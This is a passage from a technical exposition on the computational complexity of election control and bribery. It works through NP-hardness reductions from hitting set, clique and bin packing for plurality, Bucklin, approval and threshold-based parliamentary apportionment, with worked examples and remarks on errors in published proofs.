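For *partition of candidates*, the chair chooses some candidates for a preliminary round, and its winner faces the unchosen candidates in the final. The chair puts P, P\* and the hitting set into the preliminary round. In the example, these are P, P\*, a and b, and P is eliminated by one vote. Conversely, if P does not win overall, then P failed to win some round, and the candidates in that round give a hitting set. The same reasoning covers a run-off between the winners of two preliminary rounds. Since P never ties for first place, the result does not depend on whether tied candidates advance.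 *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (2022) reuses the construction unchanged for partition of candidates under the co-winner convention.

### Dividing the voters

The chair can also divide the voters into two groups for preliminary votes, followed by a final in which everyone votes. If tied candidates all advance, the chair can use a tie to choose the finalists. In the example, the chair puts three voters into the first group: one from P\*'s block, one who ranks a first and P\* second, and one who ranks b first and P\* second. P\*, a and b tie with one vote each and all advance. Only P advances from the group of the other 90 voters. The final is then the same contest between P, P\*, a and b as before, which P\* wins by 33 votes to 32.

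This time the argument in the other direction has a gap, because P might lose in both groups and never reach the final. This can happen in the example with K = 1. When all candidates stand, P has 26 first places, P\* has 21, and a has 14 if the voters for S1, S2 and S3 all list a first. The chair can put 13 of P's voters into each group, P\*'s 21 into one and a's 14 into the other. P then loses to P\* by 21 to 13 and to a by 14 to 13, although no single element hits every set.

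Hemaspaandra and colleagues close the gap by reducing from *restricted hitting set*, which allows only instances with many more elements than sets, specifically those where q(K + 1) + 1 is at most r − K. Adding K + 1 private elements to every set, as described earlier, ensures that this condition holds, so the restricted problem is still NP-complete. In the example with K = 1, this adds eight elements, for a total of 12. P's block grows to 42 voters, while P\* still has 21 first places and no element candidate can have more than 18. Any two of P's opponents have at most 39 first places combined, too few to beat P in both groups.

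With the restriction, the construction covers both the constructive and the destructive problem when tied candidates advance. If ties eliminate candidates instead, at most one candidate emerges from each group, so an algorithm can check every possible outcome and the problem is easy.

### The correction of March 2026

In March 2026 Hemaspaandra and colleagues published a correction to a different result in the paper, about dividing the voters under approval voting when tied candidates advance. Their polynomial-time algorithm for preventing a candidate from winning this way sometimes returned "impossible" when the chair could succeed.

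Their counterexample has seven voters and three candidates, here called x, y and z, and the chair wants to stop z. Two voters approve x and z, three approve y and z, one approves only x, and one approves x and y. The old algorithm found no solution for this election because nobody approves only y. But if the chair groups the first two voters with the one who approves only x, x beats z in that group by three approvals to two. In the other group, y beats z by four to three, so z never reaches the final.

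The corrected algorithm handles such cases, so the problem remains easy. The correction doesn't affect the hitting set proofs, which concern plurality and don't use this algorithm.

### Bucklin voting and a second restricted problem

Under *Bucklin voting*, which Grand Junction, Colorado, used from 1909 to 1922, voters rank all the candidates. A candidate with a majority of first places wins. If there is none, the count adds second places, then third places and so on until a candidate has been counted on a majority of ballots. If several candidates reach a majority at the same stage, the one counted on the most ballots wins.

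Erdélyi, Piras and Rothe (2010), in *Bucklin Voting is Broadly Resistant to Control*, adapted the plurality construction to Bucklin voting. They added a third main candidate, who takes first place on every set voter's and element voter's ballot. Nobody has a majority of first places, so second places decide the election, as first places did under plurality. P is second on a set's ballots if no member of that set stands, and third or lower otherwise.

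A drawback of this device is that the third candidate also collects votes. Each element adds four ballots on which the third candidate is first or second, but only two on which P is. With 20 elements, two sets and K = 2, the third candidate would beat P by 99 to 81 before the chair had added anyone, so the reduction would map every such instance to a yes-instance.

Erdélyi and colleagues therefore required more sets than elements, and K smaller than the number of elements. They also called their version restricted hitting set, although its condition is roughly the opposite of the 2007 one. Both conditions are meant to keep certain candidates' scores within bounds. The proof for fallback voting in *Control Complexity in Fallback Voting*, on which the Bucklin version builds, could use ordinary hitting set. Fallback voting combines Bucklin with approval voting and lets voters leave candidates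 off their ballots, and a candidate gets no points from a ballot that omits them.

The new restriction also leaves the problem NP-complete. If an instance has too few sets, one adds a new element e and enough copies of the set {e}, and increases K by one. The running example has four elements and four sets, so it needs two copies of {e}, which gives five elements, six sets and K = 3. Every hitting set must contain e, which leaves two choices for the original sets, as before.

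This construction covers constructive and destructive control by adding or partitioning candidates, as well as destructive control by deleting them. Constructive control by deletion again needs its own proof, in which the deleted candidates form the hitting set. The favoured candidate starts level with K + 1 others, at least one of whom must survive K deletions, so the favourite has to reach a majority one stage earlier. To do this, the favourite must move up a place on one ballot for each set. Each of these ballots ranks the set's members above the favourite, along with dummy candidates who are above the favourite only on that set's ballot. Deleting a dummy therefore helps with only one set, and the chair could always delete a member of that set instead.

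A later and larger study, *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues, 2011), kept restricted hitting set for partitioning candidates but replaced it with *dominating set* for adding and deleting them. Dominating set is the problem of choosing K points in a graph so that every other point has a chosen neighbour. The change yields a stronger kind of hardness that concerns small values of K. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) obtains this kind of hardness from hitting set itself for adding candidates under Schulze's rule.

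## Parliamentary elections with a threshold: blocking transfers or flipping voters

Many countries give no seats to parties below a minimum share of the vote. If the votes for those parties transfer to larger ones, a briber can block some of the transfers by getting a small party over the minimum. This can take votes from P, much as a chair can by adding candidates.

Laußmann, Rothe and Seeger (2024) used this effect in *Apportionment with Thresholds* to reduce hitting set to bribery. Bredereck and colleagues give the same reduction in Theorem 12 of their 2026 paper, which merges and extends two conference papers, one of them by Laußmann and colleagues. The theorem also covers the destructive case, in which P and P\* swap roles.

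### Thresholds and lost votes

An electoral *threshold* is the number or share of votes that a party needs to receive any seats. It keeps very small parties out of parliament, which makes it easier to form a government. Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, describe the usual cautionary example, Germany's Weimar Republic. It had no threshold, and it had 15 parties in parliament by 1930 and 16 governments in 13 years. West Germany cited this experience when it introduced a 5% threshold in 1953, although historians disagree about how much the lack of a threshold contributed to the rise of National Socialism.

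The drawback is that votes for parties below the threshold do not affect how seats are allocated. In France's 2019 European Parliament election, 19.8% of votes were lost this way, as were 22% in the 2022 state election in Saarland, Germany. In Turkey's 2002 election, which had a 10% threshold, 46% of votes were lost, and one party won almost two thirds of the seats with 34% of the vote.

Thresholds remain controversial. In 2026 Milad Schubart proposed abolishing the 5% threshold in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, partly because parties willing to compromise risked narrowly missing it. Otte (2026), in *Wahlrecht als der falsche Hebel* ("Electoral Law as the Wrong Lever"), replied that the German constitution does not allow electoral law to favour parties for their willingness to compromise. Otte added that thresholds are meant precisely for situations in which the number of small parties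 is growing.

A milder reform keeps the threshold but lets voters name a second party in case their first choice misses it. Legislators proposed such laws in three German states between 2013 and 2015, but none passed. In New Zealand, an official review of electoral law found strong support for the idea but recommended a lower threshold instead, to avoid complicating the ballot.

### From votes to seats

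An *apportionment method* turns the parties' vote totals into whole numbers of seats. The *D'Hondt* method divides each party's total by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and awards the seats to the largest resulting numbers. The *Sainte-Laguë* method does the same with the divisors 1, 3, 5 and so on, which is more favorable to small parties. The *largest-remainder* method gives each party the whole-number part of its exact proportional share of the seats, then gives any leftover seats to the parties with the largest fractions. *First-past-the-post* gives every seat to the largest party. It isn't proportional, but Bredereck and colleagues include it as an extreme case.

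One of their examples has 2,052 voters, five parties, six seats and a threshold of 100 votes:

| Party | First places | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë | Largest remainder | First-past-the-post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,104 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 363 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 355 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 178 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Party 5 misses the threshold. Party 4 passes it but gets no seat under D'Hondt, because a quarter of party 1's total is 276, which is more than party 4's 178. Under Sainte-Laguë, party 1 does not win a fourth seat, because a seventh of its total is less than 178.

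The hardness proof covers all of these methods at once because it uses only one property that they share. Laußmann and colleagues call a method *majority-consistent* if no weaker party receives more seats than the party with the most support. It is hard to imagine a sensible method without this property. If there is only one seat, a majority-consistent method has to give it to a party with the highest support. The reduction uses an election with one seat, so the hardness does not depend on how the methods divide seats.

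### The second-chance mode

In the ordinary system, which Laußmann and colleagues call the *top-choice mode*, a ballot counts only if its first choice reaches the threshold. In their proposed alternative, the *second-chance mode*, voters rank the parties, and those with enough first places to reach the threshold qualify for seats. Each ballot then counts for the qualifying party it ranks highest. A party's *support* is the number of ballots that count for it.

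In the example with 2,052 voters, everyone who ranks party 5 first ranks party 2 second, so party 2's support rises from 363 to 415. This doesn't change the seats under any of the four methods, but the 52 voters now count towards a party in parliament.

In the second-chance mode, transferred votes do not help a party to qualify. Delemazure and colleagues call this rule "direct winners only" and compare it with a version of the single transferable vote, which eliminates the smallest party, transfers its votes and repeats this until every remaining party reaches the threshold. In one of their examples, 15 voters give four parties 6, 4, 3 and 2 first places, and the threshold is 5. Only the largest party qualifies in the second-chance mode. With repeated eliminations, the party that starts with 3 first places receives the votes of two eliminated parties and ends with 9 supporters, more than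 any other party.

Bredereck and colleagues recommend the second-chance mode because it makes parliament more representative and makes the best way to spend a bribery budget hard to compute. In the top-choice mode, the same problem is solvable in polynomial time for a single district under all four methods. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for a model with a threshold but no transfers, even when the briber supports a whole coalition of parties and voters have different prices. In that model, the threshold makes bribery NP-hard only when the cost of a bribe depends on how the voter's ranking changes.

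### The election in the reduction

The reduction starts from a hitting set instance with r elements, q sets and a number K that is no larger than either r or q. The parties are P\*, P and one party for each element. There is one seat, and the briber wants to make P\* win it by changing at most K ballots. Ties go to P\*, much as under the co-winner convention. The threshold is 2q + 1 first-place votes.

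For each set, two voters rank all of its members above P. The members may come in any order, but both voters use the same one. In the running example, the ballots for S1 start with a, b, those for S2 with c, a, those for S3 with d, a and those for S4 with b, c. Let γ be the number of sets whose voters put a given element first, so that γ = 1 for every element of the example. The election has these voters:

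| Start of the ballot | Number of voters | In the example, K = 2 | Whom they support before any bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P\* | 4q + 2 | 18 | P\* |
| P | 4q + K + 2 | 20 | P |
| The members of one set, then P | 2 for each set | 2 for each set | P |
| One element, then P\* | q − γ for each element | 3 for each element | P\* |
| One element, then P | q − γ for each element | 3 for each element | P |

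The *set voters*, in the third row, encode the hitting set instance. Their votes pass to P if no member of their set qualifies. Otherwise the votes go to a qualifying member, and P gets none of them, regardless of which member receives them or how many qualify.

Each element party gets 2γ first places from set voters and 2(q − γ) from the padding voters in the last two rows, for a total of 2q, one short of the threshold. A lower total would not always work, because one element might come first on the ballots of all q sets. With this padding, lifting any element party over the threshold takes one bribe, however many sets contain the element, just as each element adds one to the size of a hitting set.

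Half of each element's padding voters rank P\* second and half rank P second. When the element party qualifies, P\* and P both lose q − γ votes, so the difference between them stays the same. The proof would fail if all the padding voters ranked P second. Suppose the voters for S1, S2 and S3 all put a first and those for S4 put b first. Then a has two padding voters, b has six, and c and d have eight each. If the bribes made c and d qualify, P would lose 16 padding votes, six set votes and two bribed votes, a total of 24. If they made a and b qualify, P would lose only 18 votes (eight padding, eight set and two bribed), although a and b hit every set and c and d miss S1.

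The first two rows give P\* and P enough first places to qualify whatever the briber does. Even if all K bribes took first places from one of them, it would keep at least 3q + 2. The lower places on their supporters' ballots therefore never matter.

Each set has one element that comes first on its ballots, so the values of γ add up to q. P\* therefore starts with support (r + 3)q + 2 and P with (r + 5)q + K + 2. P leads by 2q + K votes, of which 2q come from the set voters and K from P having more first places. In the example, P has 40 votes and P\* has 30. There are 2qr + 8q + K + 4 voters, or 70 in the example, which is polynomial in the size of the instance.

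In the top-choice mode, only first places would count, so P would lead P\* by 20 to 18 on the same ballots. Persuading one of P's voters to switch to P\* would tie the two at 19 and give P\* the seat.

### Two uses for a bribe

The briber can *lift* an element party by paying one of P's voters to put that party first. The bribe takes one vote from P. For each set that contains the element, it also blocks two votes from reaching P, unless another lifted party has already blocked them.

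The other useful bribe *flips* a voter from P to P\*. P loses a vote and P\* gains one, so the gap shrinks by two votes.

| Bribe | How much it closes the gap | In the example, as the first bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Lift an element party | 1, plus 2 for each set it is the first to hit | 7 for a, 5 for b or c, 3 for d |
| Flip a voter | 2 | 2 |

A lift is therefore worth more than a flip if it hits a new set, and less if it doesn't. The briber might hit most of the sets cheaply, skip a few that are hard to hit, and spend the rest of the budget on flips. The proof has to show that this strategy never lets P\* win when there is no hitting set of size K.

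### A hitting set wins the seat

Suppose some set of at most K elements hits every set. If it has fewer than K elements, we add arbitrary ones to bring it up to K, as in the reduction to approval bribery. The briber pays K of P's voters to each put a different one of these element parties first. All K of these parties then qualify. P loses the votes of all 2q set voters and the K bribed voters, which removes its whole lead, and P\* wins the tie.

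An element party must not take the seat from both of them. A lifted party has 2q + 1 first places and can receive further votes only from the 2q set voters, so its support is at most 4q + 1. P\* has at least its own 4q + 2 first places, so it is ahead of every element party. By majority consistency and the rule for ties, P\* gets the seat.

The results for the example with K = 2 are:

| Bribes | P\* | P | Strongest element party | Who wins the seat? |
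|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | None qualifies | P |
| Lift a and b | 24 | 24 | a with 13 | P\*, on the tie |
| Lift a and c | 24 | 24 | a and c with 11 each | P\*, on the tie |
| Lift a and d | 24 | 26 | a with 11 | P |
| Lift b and c | 24 | 26 | b with 11 | P |
| Lift a, flip one voter | 28 | 29 | a with 13 | P |
| Flip two voters | 32 | 38 | None qualifies | P |

When the briber lifts a and b, P\* loses three padding votes for each and falls from 30 to 24. P loses the same six padding votes, all eight set votes and the two bribed voters, and falls from 40 to 24. Party a has 9 first places and also receives the votes for S2 and S3, because their first choices, c and d, do not qualify. Its total is then 13 votes, below the maximum of 4q + 1 = 17.

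If the briber lifts a and d instead, nothing blocks the two votes for S4, and P wins by those two votes. If the briber lifts a and flips one voter, P falls one vote short.

Bredereck and colleagues give the final support of P\* and P as 4q + 2 each, which would be 18 in the example. They leave out the padding votes of the element parties that still don't qualify, here three for c and three for d on each side. The omission is harmless because P\* and P get the same number of these votes, which can only put P\* further ahead of the element parties.

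### Why flipping voters cannot replace a hitting set

Suppose the briber lifts x element parties that together miss ℓ of the sets, and uses the other K − x bribes to flip voters from P to P\*. The lifts close the gap by x + 2(q − ℓ) and the flips close it by 2(K − x). Subtracting both from 2q + K leaves P with a lead of

x + 2ℓ − K.

P\* wins exactly when x + 2ℓ ≤ K. Under plurality control, the condition for P\* to overtake P was x + (K + 1)ℓ ≤ K, where x was the number of added candidates. In both conditions, each element adds 1 to the left side and each missed set adds a penalty, but the penalty is 2 here instead of K + 1.

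A briber with a large budget can overcome a penalty of 2. With K = 3 in the running example, P starts with 41 votes and P\* with 30. Lifting a and flipping two voters leaves both with 29, and P\* wins although a does not hit S4. The reduction still gives the right answer because a hitting set with at most three elements exists. A successful bribery doesn't have to identify a hitting set, as long as it can succeed only when one exists.

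To prove that this is always so, suppose no K elements hit every set. Then x + ℓ must be at least K + 1, because otherwise adding a member of each missed set to the lifted elements would give a hitting set of at most K elements. The number of missed sets is therefore at least K − x + 1. In other words, x elements can hit at most

q − 1 − (K − x)

sets. With x = K this is the obvious bound of q − 1, since K elements must miss at least one set. Each element fewer lowers the bound by one, because every unused element could have hit at least one more set.

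The lifts and flips together can then close the gap by at most

2(q − 1 − (K − x)) + x + 2(K − x) = 2(q − 1) + x.

P's lead was 2q + K, so P stays ahead by at least 2 + (K − x) votes. Each flip closes the gap by two votes, but using a bribe for it means giving up at least one set, worth two votes, as well as the one vote that a lift takes directly from P. Flipping therefore increases the shortfall.

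Bredereck and colleagues write K″ for x and state the bound on hit sets without proving it. They give the bound as 2(q − 1 − (K − K″)) sets, but this is the number of votes those sets control. The calculation that follows is correct.

With K = 1 the running example has no hitting set, and P starts with 39 votes to 30. The possible bribes give these results:

| Bribe | Sets missed | P\* | P |
|---|---|---|---|
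| Lift a | S4 | 27 | 29 |
| Lift b | S2, S3 | 27 | 31 |
| Lift c | S1, S3 | 27 | 31 |
| Lift d | S1, S2, S4 | 27 | 33 |
| Flip one voter | All four | 31 | 38 |

The closest attempt, lifting a, falls two votes short, exactly as the bound predicts for x = 1.

### Bribes of any other kind

The briber may choose set voters or padding voters as well as voters from P's own block, and may change their ballots in any way. The published proof treats these cases briefly, but one argument covers them all.

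Suppose x element parties qualify after a bribery of at most K voters. Each started one first-place vote short of the threshold, so at least x bribed voters must now rank one of these parties first. If the same x parties had qualified with every ballot unchanged, the padding votes would cancel out and only the votes from the ℓ missed sets would still go to P, giving P a lead of K + 2ℓ.

Suppose the briber changes the bribed ballots one at a time. If the new ballot puts one of the x parties first, P may lose a vote but P\* cannot gain one, so the lead falls by at most one. Any other change reduces the lead by at most two. At least x of the changes are of the first kind, so P still leads by at least K + 2ℓ − x − 2(K − x) = x + 2ℓ − K. This is the lead that remains after x lifts and K − x flips of P's voters, so no other bribery can do better.

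In the example with K = 2, the briber could pay one of S4's voters to put a first and the other to vote for P\*. This would keep both of the votes that lifting a fails to block from reaching P. But P would still win by 29 votes to 28, just as when both bribes go to voters from P's own block, because each vote counts once for P whether it comes from that block or from a set voter.

This completes the proof of NP-hardness. The problem is also in NP if the apportionment method runs in polynomial time, so it is NP-complete under D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë, largest remainder and first-past-the-post. Laußmann and colleagues assume that the hitting set instance has at least four sets, but the argument above does not need this assumption.

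### How many voters each set needs

The construction gives each set two voters. To see why, let each set have w voters instead. The threshold becomes wq + 1, P\* gets 2wq + 2 first places, P gets K more than that, and P's initial lead becomes wq + K. If no K elements hit every set, x lifts and K − x flips close the gap by at most

w(q − 1 − (K − x)) + x + 2(K − x),

which leaves P ahead by at least

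w + (w − 1)(K − x).

| Voters per set | P's smallest possible lead without a hitting set | Effect of each flip on this bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 + (K − x) | Raises it by 1 |
| 3 | 3 + 2(K − x) | Raises it by 2 |
| K + 1 | K + 1 + K(K − x) | Raises it by K |

One voter per set would be enough for this part of the proof. Lifting a party that hits one new set would then narrow the gap by two votes, the same as flipping a voter, and P would still finish at least one vote ahead.

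With one voter per set, however, the padding can fail. An element party has γ first places from set voters and needs wq − γ = q − γ from padding voters, half of whom must rank P\* second and half P, which is impossible when q − γ is odd. Raising the common total doesn't help if one element party comes first for an even number of sets and another for an odd number, since one of the two always needs an odd number of padding voters. With two voters per set, each element party needs 2(q − γ) padding voters, which is always an even number.

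If each set had K + 1 voters, flips within the budget could not make up for a missed set, just as a missed set cannot be made up for in Hemaspaandra and colleagues' plurality construction. Using two voters per set keeps the election smaller.

### Ties and the spare vote

In the reduction to approval bribery, changing the starting score of P\* by a single vote broke the proof. This reduction uses two voters per set, so it still works if one of P's supporters is removed, which reduces the initial lead to 2q + K − 1. The briber can close the gap by 2q + K with a hitting set but by at most 2q + K − 2 without one, so the smaller lead can still be overcome only if a hitting set exists.

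With this change, P\* wins outright when the briber lifts a hitting set, and P stays ahead when there is none, so the reduction works even if ties go against P\*. In the example with K = 2, lifting a and b gives P\* a win by 24 votes to 23. With K = 1, the best bribe still leaves P ahead by 28 to 27.

Removing a second supporter breaks the reduction if ties go to P\*. With K = 1, lifting *a* would leave P\* and P at 27 votes each, and P\* would win even though *a* does not hit S4.

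### What the ballots and the transfers must allow

Each set voter's ballot must have room to list every member of a set before P. Delemazure and colleagues note that the most common proposal for a replacement vote lets voters name only two parties. Under that limit, a set voter could name only one member of the set before P, so no other member could block the transfer. These ballots would no longer contain the overlap between elements that makes hitting set hard.

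Bribery in the second-chance mode is NP-hard even if voters may rank at most three parties. Hitting set remains NP-hard when every set has two members, and each set voter's ballot then names two element parties and P, as in the running example. No other voter needs to name more than two parties.

The proof also depends on transferring votes only once. Under the version of the single transferable vote that Delemazure and colleagues study, the four element parties in the example would tie for last place with 8 first places each, one short of the threshold. If the rule eliminated d first, the two votes for S3 would pass to a, which would reach 10 and stay in the count without a bribe. The briber could then block some of P's votes without bribing anyone, and the number of bribes would no longer correspond to the size of the hitting set. In the second-chance mode, only first places count towards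 the threshold, so a party with 8 can cross it only if a bribe gives it a ninth.

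## Destructive bribery: keeping a candidate from winning

In destructive bribery, the briber wants to keep the distinguished candidate, P, from being the unique winner. If the voting rule always elects someone, this problem is no harder than constructive bribery, up to a polynomial factor. P fails to be the unique winner exactly when some other candidate wins or ties for first place. With m candidates, it is therefore enough to run the constructive algorithm m − 1 times, checking for each other candidate whether K bribes can make that candidate a co-winner.

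Hemaspaandra and colleagues make this argument for control in a footnote and credit Conitzer and Sandholm with the same observation in a different setting. So if making a candidate a co-winner is easy under such a rule, stopping a candidate cannot be hard unless P = NP.

The argument fails for Condorcet voting, which sometimes elects nobody, so the briber can stop P without making anyone else win. It must also account for ties. If the briber has to keep P from even tying for first place, a bribe that leaves x and y tied one vote ahead of P succeeds, although neither is a unique winner. Under a rule that compares scores, it is then enough to check whether some candidate can finish ahead of P.

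The converse is false, since destructive bribery is often much easier than constructive bribery.

### Stopping a candidate under approval voting

In the reduction to approval bribery, P\* could win only if every rival lost an approval. A briber who wants to stop P needs only one rival to overtake P, and can choose which one.

Fix a rival R. A bribed voter does P the most harm by approving R alone, and the effect depends on the original ballot:

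| The voter originally approved | Reduction in P's lead over R |
|---|---|
| P but not R | 2 |
| Both | 1 |
| Neither | 1 |
| R but not P | 0 |

The briber should start with the voters in the first row. P's lead over R equals the number of voters in that row minus the number in the last row, so the first row always has enough voters to close the gap. If P leads by g approvals, g/2 bribes, rounded up, let R catch up. Putting R strictly ahead takes g/2 bribes, rounded down, plus one. If P and R are tied and every voter approves both or neither, any single bribe puts R ahead. The algorithm repeats this for each rival and keeps the cheapest result, which comes from the runner-up if all voters cost the same.

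In the approval election for the running example with K = 2, R1 to R4 have 4 approvals each. If five more voters approve only R1, it leads with 9. Paying three of them to approve R2 instead leaves R1 with 6 approvals and R2 with 7. The calculation uses only the totals, so it doesn't matter which elements belong to which sets.

Individual prices complicate this only slightly. For each rival, the algorithm tries every pair of numbers i and j, bribing the i cheapest voters from the first row and the j cheapest from the second and third rows together. *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski, 2018) uses an algorithm of this kind for k-approval. It works because, once the rival is fixed, bribing a given voter changes the gap between the rival's score and the candidate's by a fixed amount, no matter who else is bribed.

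### The margin of victory and shift bribery

The smallest budget that can stop the winner is the election's *margin of victory*. Under approval voting, it is about half the winner's lead. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski note that several researchers, including Xia, studied destructive bribery under this name.

Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski study *shift bribery*, in which the briber can only move the distinguished candidate P up or down on the ballots and pays more for longer moves. In the constructive version, the briber moves P up. They let the destructive briber move P down instead, because under most rules moving a winner up cannot make that winner lose. The general argument above doesn't apply to these two versions because they allow different bribes.

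The table below combines their results with those for ordinary bribery that Yang, Shrestha and Guo collect in *How Hard Is Bribery with Distance Restrictions?*. The *maximin* rule scores each candidate by the number of voters who prefer them in their worst head-to-head comparison. The *Copeland* rule gives a candidate a point for each head-to-head win.

| Rule | Ordinary, constructive | Ordinary, destructive | Shift, constructive | Shift, destructive |
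|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | NP-hard | In P | NP-complete | In P |
| Condorcet | NP-hard | In P | – | – |
| Maximin | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-complete | In P |
| Copeland | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under Borda, P loses j points when moved down j places, and R gains one point if P passes R. As under approval voting, each voter contributes separately to a single gap, so an algorithm can go through the voters one at a time and record the lowest price for closing each possible part of the gap. The same method solves destructive shift bribery for all other scoring rules, and a similar one works for Bucklin voting. The problem becomes hard for scoring rules only if the input includes the list of points and both the points and the prices may be very large numbers. In that case, Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski reduce from Partition, the problem of splitting a list of numbers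 into two parts with equal sums.

Maximin is the only rule in the table for which ordinary and shift bribery differ in the destructive case. In shift bribery only P moves, so the rival's comparisons with candidates other than P stay the same. The algorithm needs to track only two candidates, the rival who is to overtake P and the candidate against whom P does worst. An ordinary briber can also improve the rival's other comparisons, and may have to, because the rival's score is the lowest result across all its comparisons. For each comparison that must improve, the briber then needs to bribe enough voters who ranked the other candidate above the rival. Choosing these voters is again a covering problem.

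### Why Copeland stays hard

The proof for Copeland reduces from *clique*, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k points that are all joined to each other. The graph in the running example contains a triangle on a, b and c, so for k = 3 the answer is yes.

Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski create a candidate for each point and each line of the graph. For each line, one ballot ranks P first, then the line's two endpoints, then the line itself, and a second ballot with the reverse order cancels it out. Further voters are added so that P beats each line's candidate by one vote and each point's candidate by 2k − 3 votes. Moving P below a line's candidate on one ballot is therefore enough to reverse that result, while reversing the result against a point's candidate takes k − 1 ballots.

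P leads the runner-up by as many points as a clique of size k has vertices and edges. For k = 3, the lead is 3 + 3 = 6 points. Moving P down one place costs one unit, and the budget is three units per edge of the clique, or 9 units for k = 3.

With this budget, the briber can move P down three places on the ballots for S1, S2 and S4, the sides of the triangle. P then falls below each of the three lines once and below each of a, b and c twice. It loses six head-to-head contests as a result, enough to let the runner-up tie. If the briber chooses S1, S2 and S3 instead, P falls below a three times but below b, c and d only once each, so it loses only four contests, three to the lines and one to a.

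If the briber reverses x fewer contests with lines, x more points must beat P, and the total cost exceeds the budget by at least x(k − 2). So when k > 2, the briber can stay within the budget only by using a clique.

In this proof, the briber wants ballots whose endpoints coincide as often as possible, because moves past a point's candidate achieve nothing until there are k − 1 of them. A hitting set, by contrast, must spread out enough to reach every set.

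### Denying a party its seat

In the second-chance mode, stopping a party is as hard as helping one. Bredereck and colleagues prove this half of Theorem 12 by swapping the roles of P\* and P and allowing the despised party, now P, no seats. The election stays the same, but the briber now wants any party other than P to get the seat. If K elements hit every set, lifting their parties over the threshold gives the seat to P\*, as before.

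Lifting a hitting set leaves P and P\* tied, so this step works only if the tie is broken against P. Bredereck and colleagues break ties by a fixed order of the parties, and their algorithms for the top-choice mode put the distinguished party first. That order suits the constructive problem, in which the distinguished party is P\*. In the destructive problem the distinguished party is P, so P would win the tie and keep the seat, and the reduction would map yes-instances to no-instances. Reversing the order fixes this, as does removing one of P's supporters, which, as shown earlier, makes the reduction work however ties are broken.

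Suppose that no K elements hit every set. The constructive proof shows that P stays ahead of P\*, but the briber would also succeed if an element party overtook P, which that proof did not need to rule out. Its bound of 4q + 1 on an element party's support assumes one bribe for each lifted party, but a briber who only wants to stop P might spend the whole budget on one of them. The bound then rises to 4q + K, while P is sure of only 4q + 2 votes after losing K supporters, so these bounds alone do not protect P when K ≥ 2.

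The absence of a hitting set does protect P. By the bound from the constructive proof, x elements can then hit at most q − 1 − (K − x) sets, so a single element e belongs to at most q − K. After the bribery, only three groups of voters can count for its party:

- its own padding voters, of whom there are at most 2q;
- the voters for the sets that contain e, of whom there are at most 2(q − K);
- the bribed voters, of whom there are at most K.

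All other ballots rank P or P\* above e, and both always qualify because K is at most q. The element party therefore has at most 4q − K votes, at least K + 2 fewer than P. P keeps the seat, and the destructive problem is NP-hard.

In the running example with K = 1, lifting a gives its party only 13 votes, against 29 for P. With K = 2, the briber could pay two of P's supporters to put a first, but party a would rise only to 14 votes and P would still have 29.

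This reduction encodes the sets differently from the one for approval voting, which is why it works where that one fails. Each set is a block of votes that pass to P, and the budget is so tight that the briber must stop all of these blocks from reaching P. The reduction needs only one rival, P\*. Fixing that rival in advance doesn't make the problem easy, because the value of a bribe depends on which other bribes the briber makes. Lifting b closes the gap by five votes if it is the first bribe, but by only three if the briber has already lifted a.

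### Elections with several districts

Bredereck and colleagues prove that, under first-past-the-post, making a given party the strongest through bribery is NP-complete, while the problem of preventing a party from being the strongest is solvable in polynomial time. Here the strongest party is the one with the most seats overall, each district distributes its own seats, and votes for parties below the threshold don't transfer.

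The destructive algorithm fixes a rival and computes how many bribes the rival needs to win each district. It then chooses districts by solving a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This is easy here because the numbers are small. Districts that P held count double, since P loses the seats that the rival gains. The published algorithm leaves out the possibility of passing one of P's districts to a third party, which may take fewer bribes, but one can add this as another option for each district.

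For D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and the largest-remainder method, the paper reports that both problems are NP-complete and that they remain hard in a stronger sense when there are few districts. The proof for few districts appears to fail in the destructive case.

The constructive proof starts from bin packing, the problem of deciding whether given numbers can exactly fill k bins of size b. Each bin becomes a district, and each number becomes a party with one seat in every district. P\* starts with no seats and can gain at most one per district, and each gain takes b votes. P\* can finish ahead of everyone only if every number's party loses a seat in some district, and the votes this requires correspond to a packing.

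The destructive version adds P and gives P and P\* safe seats, so that P\* overtakes P by gaining one seat in each of the k districts. The parties that represent the numbers are now too weak to affect the outcome, so they do not all have to lose a seat. In each district, P\* can gain the seat by taking b votes, including enough from one of these parties to tie with it. This works whether or not a packing exists, so the reduction maps every instance to a yes-instance.

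The approach used for first-past-the-post seems to extend to these methods. After fixing a rival, one can compute the best result for each possible number of bribes in each district and then combine the districts. This would take polynomial time because the paper measures running time relative to the number of voters. A polynomial-time algorithm would contradict the reported NP-completeness unless P = NP.

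### Excluding several candidates from a committee

*On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting* (Yang, 2020) studies elections of a fixed-size committee in which the briber wants to keep a given group of candidates out of every winning committee.

Under approval voting, the problem is in P if the briber pays for each approval added or each approval deleted. To add approvals, for example, the briber finds the despised candidate with the most approvals, then raises the closest acceptable candidates above that total until there are enough to fill the committee.

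If one bribe changes a whole ballot, the problem is NP-hard even for a committee of one. In Yang's reduction from exact cover, the briber wants every candidate but one to lose. That would make the remaining candidate the sole winner, so this case is equivalent to constructive bribery. The earlier reduction from hitting set for unique winners works in the same way if the briber wants every rival that represents a set to lose.

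Yang also shows that the problem can be hard with a single despised candidate, P, if the committee is larger. To keep P off a committee of k members, the briber needs k candidates to finish ahead of P. Yang again reduces from clique, using graphs in which all points have the same number of neighbours. Each line of the graph has a voter who approves everyone except the line's two endpoints. Bribing this voter to approve everyone except P takes one approval from P and gives one to each endpoint.

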